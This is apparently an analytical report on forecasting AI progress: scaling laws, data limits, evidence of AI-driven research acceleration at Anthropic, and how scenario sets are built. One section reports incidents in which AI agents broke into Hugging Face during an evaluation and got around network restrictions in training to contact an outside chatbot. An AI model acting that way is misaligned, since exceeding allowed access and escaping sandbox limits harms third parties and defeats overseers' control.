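The rule changed in March 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow equally fast, each as the square root of compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size trained with about the same compute. They traced part of the disagreement with the earlier rule to the experiments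 behind it, which had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the adjustments made to a model during training) for runs of every length.

| For a thousandfold rise in compute | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 155-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 32-fold | 32-fold |

A forecaster who had predicted training compute perfectly would still have been wrong about model size and the demand for text. No test on the historical series could have detected the coming break, because developers had consistently followed a mistaken recommendation and the series looked smooth. An experiment revealed the break, and developers recognised it almost immediately because the results also showed what to do instead.

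### When human text runs out

The new rule made text scarcer, because developers now needed much more of it to make the best use of additional compute. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text that people produce. They forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

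In 2024 they revised the forecast to say that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Their view of the supply had changed because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work as well as curated collections, and because developers could train on the same text several times without it losing much of its value.

The 2022 deadline has passed without an obvious halt. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. If training sets kept growing at the usual 2.7-fold a year, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in mid-2027, so it is too early to judge the revised forecast.

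The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that developers would run out of human text may never get a clean test, because developers have moved towards synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which weakens the link between the stock of human text and the size of a training run. The forecast probably encouraged some of that shift. Villalobos and colleagues were right that human text is finite and that demand was growing much faster than supply. It was harder to forecast what would count as usable text and how developers would respond as it became scarce.

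### GPT-5

GPT-5 ended the GPT series' run of hundredfold increases in training compute, and probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to more effective post-training. By its rough figures, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training until late 2024. The methods behind reasoning models then let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

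On those numbers, 20 million dollars of pretraining plus 2 million of post-training could match 200 million plus 2 million, which explains why a smaller run was attractive. Applying the new methods to the largest model would have taken more experiments and post-training data, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was unwilling to wait for them. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he thinks OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

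Some forecasters had expected a slowdown. The forum post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicted that land regulations, energy production and construction times would hold back the generation after GPT-5. The break came one generation earlier, when a cheaper way to improve performance became available.

Epoch AI published its analysis about seven weeks after GPT-5's release and relied on estimates because OpenAI had disclosed no compute figures. Signs of the change were already visible. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year. Forecasters who tracked only the largest runs would have missed that the best models were no longer the largest.

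Epoch AI expects the break to be temporary. By one estimate, developers are increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, post-training would match pretraining in eight months, and further growth would then require larger runs overall. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the largest training run with a public compute estimate that month was still Grok 4's, so outsiders can't yet check the prediction.

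### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers interrupted training for reasons unrelated to cost or supply. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

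OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported that the pause covered all other training of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

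The three departures from trend that Epoch AI had found most credible in 2025 did not include developers stopping their own training for safety. Company policy was also a poor guide to whether they would stop. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported that month.

Everyone learned of these interruptions from the companies' announcements. The interruptions were too short to detect in compute data. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 6% below trend. Sevilla and colleagues expect most estimates of a model's compute to be accurate only to within a factor of two, and a pause would have to last five and a half months to leave compute at half its trend level.

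A pause in training becomes a level shift if the developer doesn't catch up afterwards. Data-centre construction can continue during the pause, so the developer may return with more chips and catch up. If it resumes from where it left off and grows at the old rate, the delay is permanent. A slope change would require something longer-lasting, such as a rule that makes every future run slower to approve.

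### Why people saw some breaks and missed others

People who gave warnings had usually compared two growth rates and found that one could not stay ahead of the other. This did not require finding a bend in the data first. Carey compared spending with the price of compute, Villalobos and colleagues compared demand for text with its supply, and Kahng compared the power that chips would need with what designers could manage.

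These warnings were much better at identifying a limit than at dating it. The chip planners expected a gentler slowdown than occurred, while Villalobos and colleagues set their first deadline too early. People can push a limit back by finding substitutes, or reach it early when several costs rise together. A forecaster can reasonably use a limit to rule out the far end of an extrapolation, but needs a wide range of dates for when growth will slow.

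Most of the breaks that people missed happened because developers changed how they built models. They began training on graphics chips, paid for much larger experiments, split their compute budgets differently between model size and training text, and moved effort into post-training. No physical limit forced these changes, so a search for bottlenecks would not have found them. Several also made progress faster or cheaper, and forecasters who look for obstacles are less likely to look for such improvements.

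This comparison may make the people who gave warnings look more reliable than they are. Because the trend did end, Carey's argument is easier to remember than similar arguments about trends that continued. Without a full list of warnings, including the false alarms, nobody can work out how much confidence a new warning deserves.

These cases allow a rough estimate of how often to expect a break. Since 2010, frontier training compute has had one fairly clear slope change, around 2018. The jump to large-scale models in 2015 and the shift towards post-training in 2025 are disputed candidates. One to three breaks in 16 years is a rate of 6% to 19% a year, which gives an 18% to 46% chance of at least one within three years. Even that range is too narrow, because if only the 2018 break counts, one event in 16 years is compatible with any yearly rate from under 1% to about 30%.

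## Whether AI progress has accelerated since 2024

AI progress may have accelerated twice, first in 2024, around the release of the first reasoning models, and again in about October 2025. Anyone can test for the first acceleration with public scores, but the evidence for the second comes mostly from models that Anthropic has not released. A forecaster can accept the first and still doubt the second.

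### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for the 2024 break in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI built the two indexes with a formula like the ECI's, applied to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. The mathematics index covers problems from school competitions to research level.

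Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The table lists them from the slowest implied growth to the fastest. Here y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One trend for reasoning models, one for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a break | Constant, with at most one change |
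| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slowly accelerating |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steadily accelerating |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Accelerating |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Growing by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

Since the time horizon is already in logs, even the global linear curve means exponential growth in the horizon itself.

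Epoch AI used expanding-window backtests to compare the curves. The first forecasts used data up to June 2024 for the ECI, and up to dates between January 2024 and January 2025 for the other measures. Epoch AI recorded errors up to 12 months ahead but chose in advance to use the six-month error as its main criterion, so that it could not pick whichever horizon gave the most striking result.

A single unusual model can change which curve performs best, so Epoch AI reran the comparison, leaving out one observation at a time. It counted any curve that beat the original best performer in at least 5% of the reruns as a contender. It also prepared the data in four ways, for instance by using only record-setting models or by filling in daily values between records. Daily values help because a developer that releases models more often otherwise adds more points to the chart, which can look like faster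 progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so both the level and the slope changed. For the time horizon, this faster rate would cut the doubling time to between a third and a half of its length for other models.

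This is good evidence that a single straight line from 2023 no longer works, but weaker evidence about what to use instead. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a growth rate. A six-month test hardly separates curves that later diverge enormously, such as a pair of straight lines and a hyperbola. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models were the group to separate out, which a forecaster in early 2024 did not know.

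The label "reasoning" covers several changes developers made within months of each other. They let models use more compute when answering, put more reinforcement learning into post-training, and trained models to write out their reasoning. If only one of these changes caused the faster trend, the trend could slow when that change runs into limits, but the scores don't show which change it was.

### The measure that did not bend

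A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests this is because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of work.

There may also be too little data to find a break, as WeirdML V2 has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. In the invented series used earlier to illustrate break tests, a slope fitted to four quarterly points had a standard error about half as large as the old slope. When the old trend is that uncertain, a test could easily miss a doubling of the growth rate.

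The three measures that do show acceleration are less independent than they look. They mostly score the same models, and they concentrate on programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. *METR Time Horizons* treats the ECI as a sanity check on METR's coding tasks, since the pace of improvement on both roughly doubled in early 2024. This agreement makes an error in either measure less likely, but it provides little evidence about progress outside these subjects.

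### One series, three doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave three doubling times in January 2026, depending on which models go into the fit.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 290-fold |

After two years, the fastest and slowest trends differ by a factor of 22. METR's March 2026 correction does little to narrow this gap. If the correction lowered horizons by a percentage that grew steadily to 20% over the two years of the shortest window, the doubling time for that window would rise from 89 days to about 93.

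The start of the window matters so much because the series was flat just beforehand. METR puts the time horizons of both GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, at about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, so the horizon doubled every 5.1 months if measured from GPT-4 and every 3.3 months if measured from Claude 3 Opus. A window that starts in 2024 leaves out the year without progress but includes the rebound that followed.

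Whether to include that year in the trend depends on why it was flat. If developers were between generations of models, the rapid growth afterwards was partly catching up, and the longer window is the better guide. If reasoning models started a new trend, the flat year belongs to the old one and a forecaster should drop it. Epoch AI's results favour a new trend, but its data cover much the same years.

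Todd's essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a reason to expect the horizon's growth to accelerate further. A model that can plan and correct its own errors over tasks lasting weeks may need few new skills for tasks lasting months. If so, each doubling should come sooner than the last, and a straight line on a log scale would underestimate that growth.

METR's tasks can no longer test this. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, has a corrected horizon of about 12 hours, close to the suite's 16-hour limit. The horizon would have passed 16 hours by mid-March if it doubled every 89 days, and by late April if it doubled every 196 days. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

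### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 preprint, argues that the same data are compatible with a slowdown. It fits an exponential, a flexible curve and a sigmoid (S-curve) to the individual task results from METR's original 2025 study, and concludes that a plateau in AI capabilities is plausible.

That is a fair reminder that a good exponential fit doesn't rule out a plateau, but it is weak evidence that a plateau is near, since METR saw no levelling off in the same data.

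The time horizons of the next models did not level off. Past its midpoint, an S-curve rises less in each period than in the one before. On METR's revised suite, the record time horizon rose by 106 minutes in the three and a half months from GPT-5 (214 minutes) to Opus 4.5, then by about 400 minutes in the less than three months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. A horizon growing this way has not passed the midpoint of an S-curve, though it could still level off later.

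The same models do not show a new acceleration either. According to Todd, Opus 4.6 was slightly above the post-2024 trend for a 50% success rate, but well within its error bars. The 89-day doubling time predicts about 1.8-fold growth between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, not far below the measured 2.25-fold.

Changing the statistical model can also change the estimated time horizons. METR's baseline method assumes that success falls equally steeply with task length for every AI model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data from October, finds that an alternative method predicts the AI models' successes better. A forecaster who relies on the newest few points should therefore check that any change in the trend also appears under other methods.

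### The jump at Mythos

The case for an acceleration after October 2025 rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of eight of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and found growth of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which put it five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, scored only about one point above the line, within the usual error.

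One high score can come from noise, a level shift or the start of a steeper slope. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, shows how the choice of break date affects the answer. With the break at Opus 4.6, growth rises 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. But the new slope depends on two models released two months apart, so an error of two points in the gap between their scores would change it by 12 points a year, almost as much as the old slope.

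### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

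METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the interviews and on data it could not publish, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3.

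That baseline period already includes most of the reasoning era, so METR is describing an acceleration on top of the one Epoch AI found.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the estimated acceleration. The lower end of the interval is about two standard errors below 1.9, so no acceleration, a factor of 1, is more than four standard errors below the estimate. That gap would exceed even the stricter threshold of about three standard errors that applies when a forecaster has searched for the date of the break. But the interval covers only sampling error within one analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices. At 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration, so the result depends more on those choices than on sampling error.

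METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the growth rate has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

Most of this help comes from researchers using models as assistants. Staff told METR that models do little fully autonomous work so far, though there are some signs that this will change. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people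 put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

The poll results can still be compatible with a doubling. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at work that used to fill 55% of a project, and no faster at the rest. The project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of its original time, or about half. Even if that 55% took no time at all, the project would go only about 2.2 times as fast, so any speedup beyond that would have to come from automating more of the work.

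METR found no evidence of a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident in this because it changed its view several times as it learned more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't work on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That conclusion requires the growth rate itself to keep rising. The 1.9 measures only a single change from one rate to another, so it doesn't show that the rate will keep rising.

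### Why public models show a weaker break

Outsiders who plot Anthropic's released models see less acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training what METR calls Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

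Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, without these models, it is reasonable to see a single jump at Mythos and no change in the growth rate, though he doubts that reading. The table shows how far the frontier would be above the old trend line of 13.6 points a year in each case.

| Date | One-off jump at Mythos | Growth 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
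|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5.8 points | 6.1 points |
| October 2026 | 5.8 points | 12.2 points |
| April 2027 | 5.8 points | 18.4 points |
| October 2027 | 5.8 points | 24.5 points |

The two explanations predicted almost the same score for April 2026. Only results from models later in the year can distinguish them, and many of those models are internal. The newest points also affect a fitted slope most. If models arrive at a steady pace, following a trend for 12 months instead of nine cuts the standard error of its slope by about a third.

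Even data from internal models may not be enough to tell whether progress has accelerated or only jumped once. If growth were 1.5 times as fast as before, the low end of METR's interval, the frontier would have been only 6.8 points above the old trend line in October 2026, one point more than after a one-off jump.

Mixing released and unreleased models can bias the estimated trend. Public models come out some time after their training ends, so if an analyst dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training, the newest points shift left on the chart and the slope looks steeper than it is. The comparison is fair only if every model is dated the same way.

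### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

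Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued that details of what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. This argument is plausible for research methods but less convincing for summary figures such as the growth of an efficiency index, which would show Anthropic's pace without revealing the methods behind it.

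Anthropic's earlier public account was also less alarming than its private one. In August 2026, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately called a factor above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR thought the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Although 1.97 is below two, a forecaster who read only the public statement might have assumed 1.3 or 1.5.

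Some well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the acceleration

METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio of the recent growth rate to the earlier one. If the normal earlier rate was 30% higher than the one METR measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5 without any change in the recent scores. The flat year at the start of METR's shortest time-horizon window creates the same problem.

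Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and mean that 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the Anthropic-only figure more informative. The gap might also be real, if Anthropic gets more help from AI than other developers do.

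The index also favours tasks that software or a language model can grade, and METR is unsure whether progress on messier tasks has accelerated as much. Many of the benchmarks are close to saturation, so the newest scores depend on the few that are still hard. METR also gives reasons the acceleration could be larger than measured. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

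In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If AI were about to speed up its own development sharply, the gains should appear first in research.

Flat results on such tasks are a serious objection to forecasts of automated research based directly on benchmark scores. They are weaker evidence against METR's finding, which concerns another company and well-specified tasks. METR also attributes most of the speed-up to assistance, and a model that can't complete a research project alone may still save researchers a lot of time. Scores on a test made of hard projects can also stay flat while models improve, if the models get further into each project but still fail to finish it.

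### Observations that would separate the explanations

The next two or three frontier models from Anthropic should either rule out a one-off jump or make it the better explanation. By April 2027, a lasting speed-up of 1.9 times would put them about 18 points above the old trend line. If the growth rate doubled again in October 2026, as it might if AI's contribution compounds, they would be about 31 points above it. A gap still near 6 points would mean that growth had returned to its old pace after a one-off jump. This comparison requires benchmarks hard enough that the newest models still have room to improve.

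Comparing Anthropic's internal models with those of other developers would show whether Anthropic is unusual. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so the comparison is practical. Scoring the models on one index, and dating each by the end of its training, would remove much of the doubt about the gap between 1.4 and 1.9.

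Tests that developers have not trained for would show how general the acceleration is. If scores on WeirdML V2 stay on a straight line as more results come in, a lack of data will be a poor explanation for the absence of acceleration there, and the faster progress is probably limited to the subjects that developers target. Research projects judged by experts would help more, especially if unfinished work earned partial credit. METR also needs tasks that take people weeks to complete so that its time horizon can measure growth again.

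The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the rate of progress. A company could estimate how much AI assistance speeds up research by comparing similar projects with and without access to its best model, which would be more reliable than asking researchers how productive they feel. Outsiders could look at when progress speeds up. If AI assistance drives the acceleration, progress should speed up further as researchers get better models, even when compute grows at its usual pace. If most of the acceleration came from a few discoveries in late 2025, progress should slow again as developers finish exploiting them.

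Anthropic may supply some of this evidence. On 5 November, McCandlish said the company planned to publish an analysis in the coming weeks of how fast it was progressing. Yearly figures for algorithmic efficiency going back to 2023 would be the most useful addition, because they would show whether the earlier rate was unusually low.

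## How sets of scenarios are built

Forecasters may need results from several more models to tell whether AI progress has accelerated for good or only jumped once. A government that has to set a budget before then can use scenario planning to check how each option would fare in several different futures.

### Shell and the oil shock

The best-known early scenarios come from the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, who led the work in the early 1970s, described it in two 1985 articles, *Uncharted Waters Ahead* and *Shooting the Rapids*. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often fairly accurate, so managers learn to trust them. The forecasts then fail when conditions change, which is when managers need them most.

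Shell's first set of scenarios combined the obvious uncertainties. Managers could do little with it, because they already knew those things were uncertain. Wack's team then looked for predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. His example was heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. Once it has fallen, anyone can predict that cities downstream will flood a few days later.

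Shell's team studied each large oil exporter's reserves and its need for income. Some countries with huge reserves already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising output as fast as importers expected. A sharp rise in the oil price was therefore close to certain, but its timing was uncertain. The team presented this to senior managers in September 1972, about a year before the oil embargo. By January 1974 the price had roughly quadrupled.

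Wack's team had compared two trends and seen that supply would not keep up with demand, much as Carey later compared spending on AI experiments with the falling price of compute. That comparison contributed at least as much to the team's success as writing several scenarios did. This is also a single case, reported by the person who ran it, so controlled experiments are better evidence of whether scenarios improve judgement in general.

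### The steps, in a small example

Planners start building scenarios from a decision, because the decision determines which uncertainties matter. For example, a government may have to decide how many staff and computers its AI-testing body will need in three years. The popularity of AI companions would hardly affect that budget, though it could be crucial for a health ministry.

Next they list the drivers, such as investment, chip supply, power, data, regulation and research methods, and separate what is predetermined from what is uncertain. For example, many of the data centres that will open in the next two years are already under construction. That chip supply will slow growth in training compute at some point is also predetermined, but the date is uncertain, as it was with the oil price.

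The planners then pick the few uncertainties that matter most to the decision, in this case two. Training compute either keeps growing 4.5-fold a year or slows to 2.1-fold, which is half the rate on a log scale. AI-assisted research either leaves algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year or raises it to 9-fold, which is double the rate on a log scale. Combining these outcomes gives four possible futures.

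| Future | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Rise in effective compute over three years | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 4.5x | 3x | about 2,500-fold | Large data centres open on schedule while ECI scores rise at their old pace |
| Surge | 4.5x | 9x | about 66,000-fold | ECI growth doubles at several developers, which bring forward their chip orders |
| Slowdown | 2.1x | 3x | about 260-fold | Developers cancel data centres due in two years, and ECI gains shrink |
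| Lean progress | 2.1x | 9x | about 7,000-fold | Developers cancel data centres, but new models match last year's best with a ninth of the compute |

The planners now discard any combination that makes no sense. Lean progress is the doubtful one, because a compute slowdown might slow algorithmic progress too. The planners should keep it only if someone can plausibly explain how AI systems could find large efficiency gains without large experiments, for instance by cleaning training data.

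Writing out the story also reveals consequences that are hard to see in the numbers. In Lean progress, investors lose patience with giant data centres, but cheaper methods let many smaller developers train powerful models. The testing body would then have far more models to check, and it might need extra staff more than extra computers.

An early sign is useful only if it arrives in time and differs between futures. Capability scores alone would be a poor way to distinguish the Lean progress and Steady climb scenarios, because after one year effective compute is only 1.4 times as high in Lean progress, and measurement error could easily hide that gap. Cancelled data centres would distinguish the two scenarios much sooner.

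### From hundreds of combinations to five stories

There are 2^n combinations of n yes-or-no uncertainties, so a large number of uncertainties requires a systematic way to discard most of the combinations. Morphological analysis does this by checking small groups of uncertainties for answers that can't occur together. If two particular answers are incompatible, analysts can discard a quarter of all combinations.

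For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 factors and kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact definition. For example, the answer on automated AI research is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers.

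The Centre for Future Generations then removed combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It removed the 128 combinations that had an AI arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research. That choice is debatable, because the centre's definition of an arms race requires only that both governments have launched big projects to win, and they might do so because they expect automated research, before anyone has achieved it.

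The centre also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) do not lead to large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought these futures unlikely. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, which became five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) with two endings each. The centre also changed the stories after comments from a group of 20 outside experts. The first draft of Arms Race assumed that rivalry would lead to acute conflict, and the centre added an ending with a lasting standoff.

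The British government's scientists used a similar process in 2023. They took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations, and cut these to 13 by testing every outcome against every other. Experts then voted for the five combinations they found most diverse and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set. It separates job losses from AI adoption, which makes six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5.

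| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI capability can slow, continue on trend or take off, and each of the first two trajectories has more than one scenario because other uncertainties also vary. AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but in Open Frontier widely available open-weight models lead to more growth, layoffs and cyberattacks. A department that planned only for different speeds of progress would miss these differences.

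Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, so five scenarios can cover very few of them. The Government Office for Science acknowledges leaving one gap by generally assuming that more capable AI leads to more adoption, although legal or organisational barriers could keep adoption low.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They reviewed the evidence, interviewed nine experts and sorted possible futures only by the speed of AI progress. In their four classes, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They judge all four plausible.

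Each class comes with a historical parallel and arguments for and against it. For a stall, the parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off near the sound barrier. Each class has two variants in which some abilities develop faster or slower than the rest. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but memory and learning lag behind. The variants partly make up for the scenarios having only one main dimension, but they cover only what AI can do, not who controls it or how people use it.

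### How trend data enter

The OECD set is closest to extrapolation. Hobbs and colleagues began with METR's estimate of a 137-minute time horizon for GPT-5 on software tasks and a doubling time of seven months, then drew a different curve for each class.

| Class | Assumption about the time horizon | OECD figure for mid-2030 | The same figure in eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Levels off at twice its 2025 value | 4 hours | half a day |
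| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 6 |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | 72 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | over a month | over 91 |

The last column is needed because the OECD counts a day as 24 hours, while METR measures human working time. Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives about 35,000 minutes, or 24 of the OECD's days. A reader who took this to mean 24 working days would underestimate the projection by a factor of three.

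The accelerating curve has a stranger property. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

If each doubling came 10% faster than the last, the time horizon would become infinite in August 2031. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by stopping every curve at a time horizon of one month, beyond which they think the measure is no longer useful. They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show how changing it would move the date of the Accelerates scenario. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

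The curves were soon out of date. The paper appeared on 3 February 2026, two days before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour time horizon. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, so a plateau at twice that level would now be about seven hours. None of the four curves is above seven hours for February 2026 on the revised scale. METR's error bars are wide enough that noise could explain part of the gap. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD described.

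The Government Office for Science also cites the 12-hour figure, but treats METR's data as one source among many and says its scenarios do not simply extrapolate any benchmark. It describes capability in words, such as AI that can do most of what a remote worker does. New measurements are less likely to make such a description outdated, but it is harder to tell when it has come true.

The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenario stories first and then chose growth rates for training compute to match, from 2.5x a year in Plateau to 3.5x in Take-off. These rates all fall over time as power, chips and data become scarcer. Even the fastest is below the 4x to 5x a year that Epoch AI measured, so every scenario assumes that the compute trend breaks, and none shows what happens if it holds.

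### Which breaks the sets allow

In the OECD's scenarios, every break in the trend is a slowdown, stop or speed-up in progress that begins after 2025. None of the scenario classes contains a one-off jump followed by growth at the old rate. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then level off, but they don't make that path a separate class.

The breaks in the British scenarios come later and have stated causes. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on compute, data and current methods. In Open Frontier, it slows at the same time because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. The two slowdowns would call for different responses, since stockpiling chips would help a government through a supply disruption but wouldn't give it better algorithms. In Take-Off, progress accelerates because AI research is automated.

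However, none of the five British scenarios includes a stall in AI progress. Even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than that of 2026. A department that tested its plans only against these scenarios would not check whether the plans still made sense if progress stopped soon, an outcome the OECD considers plausible.

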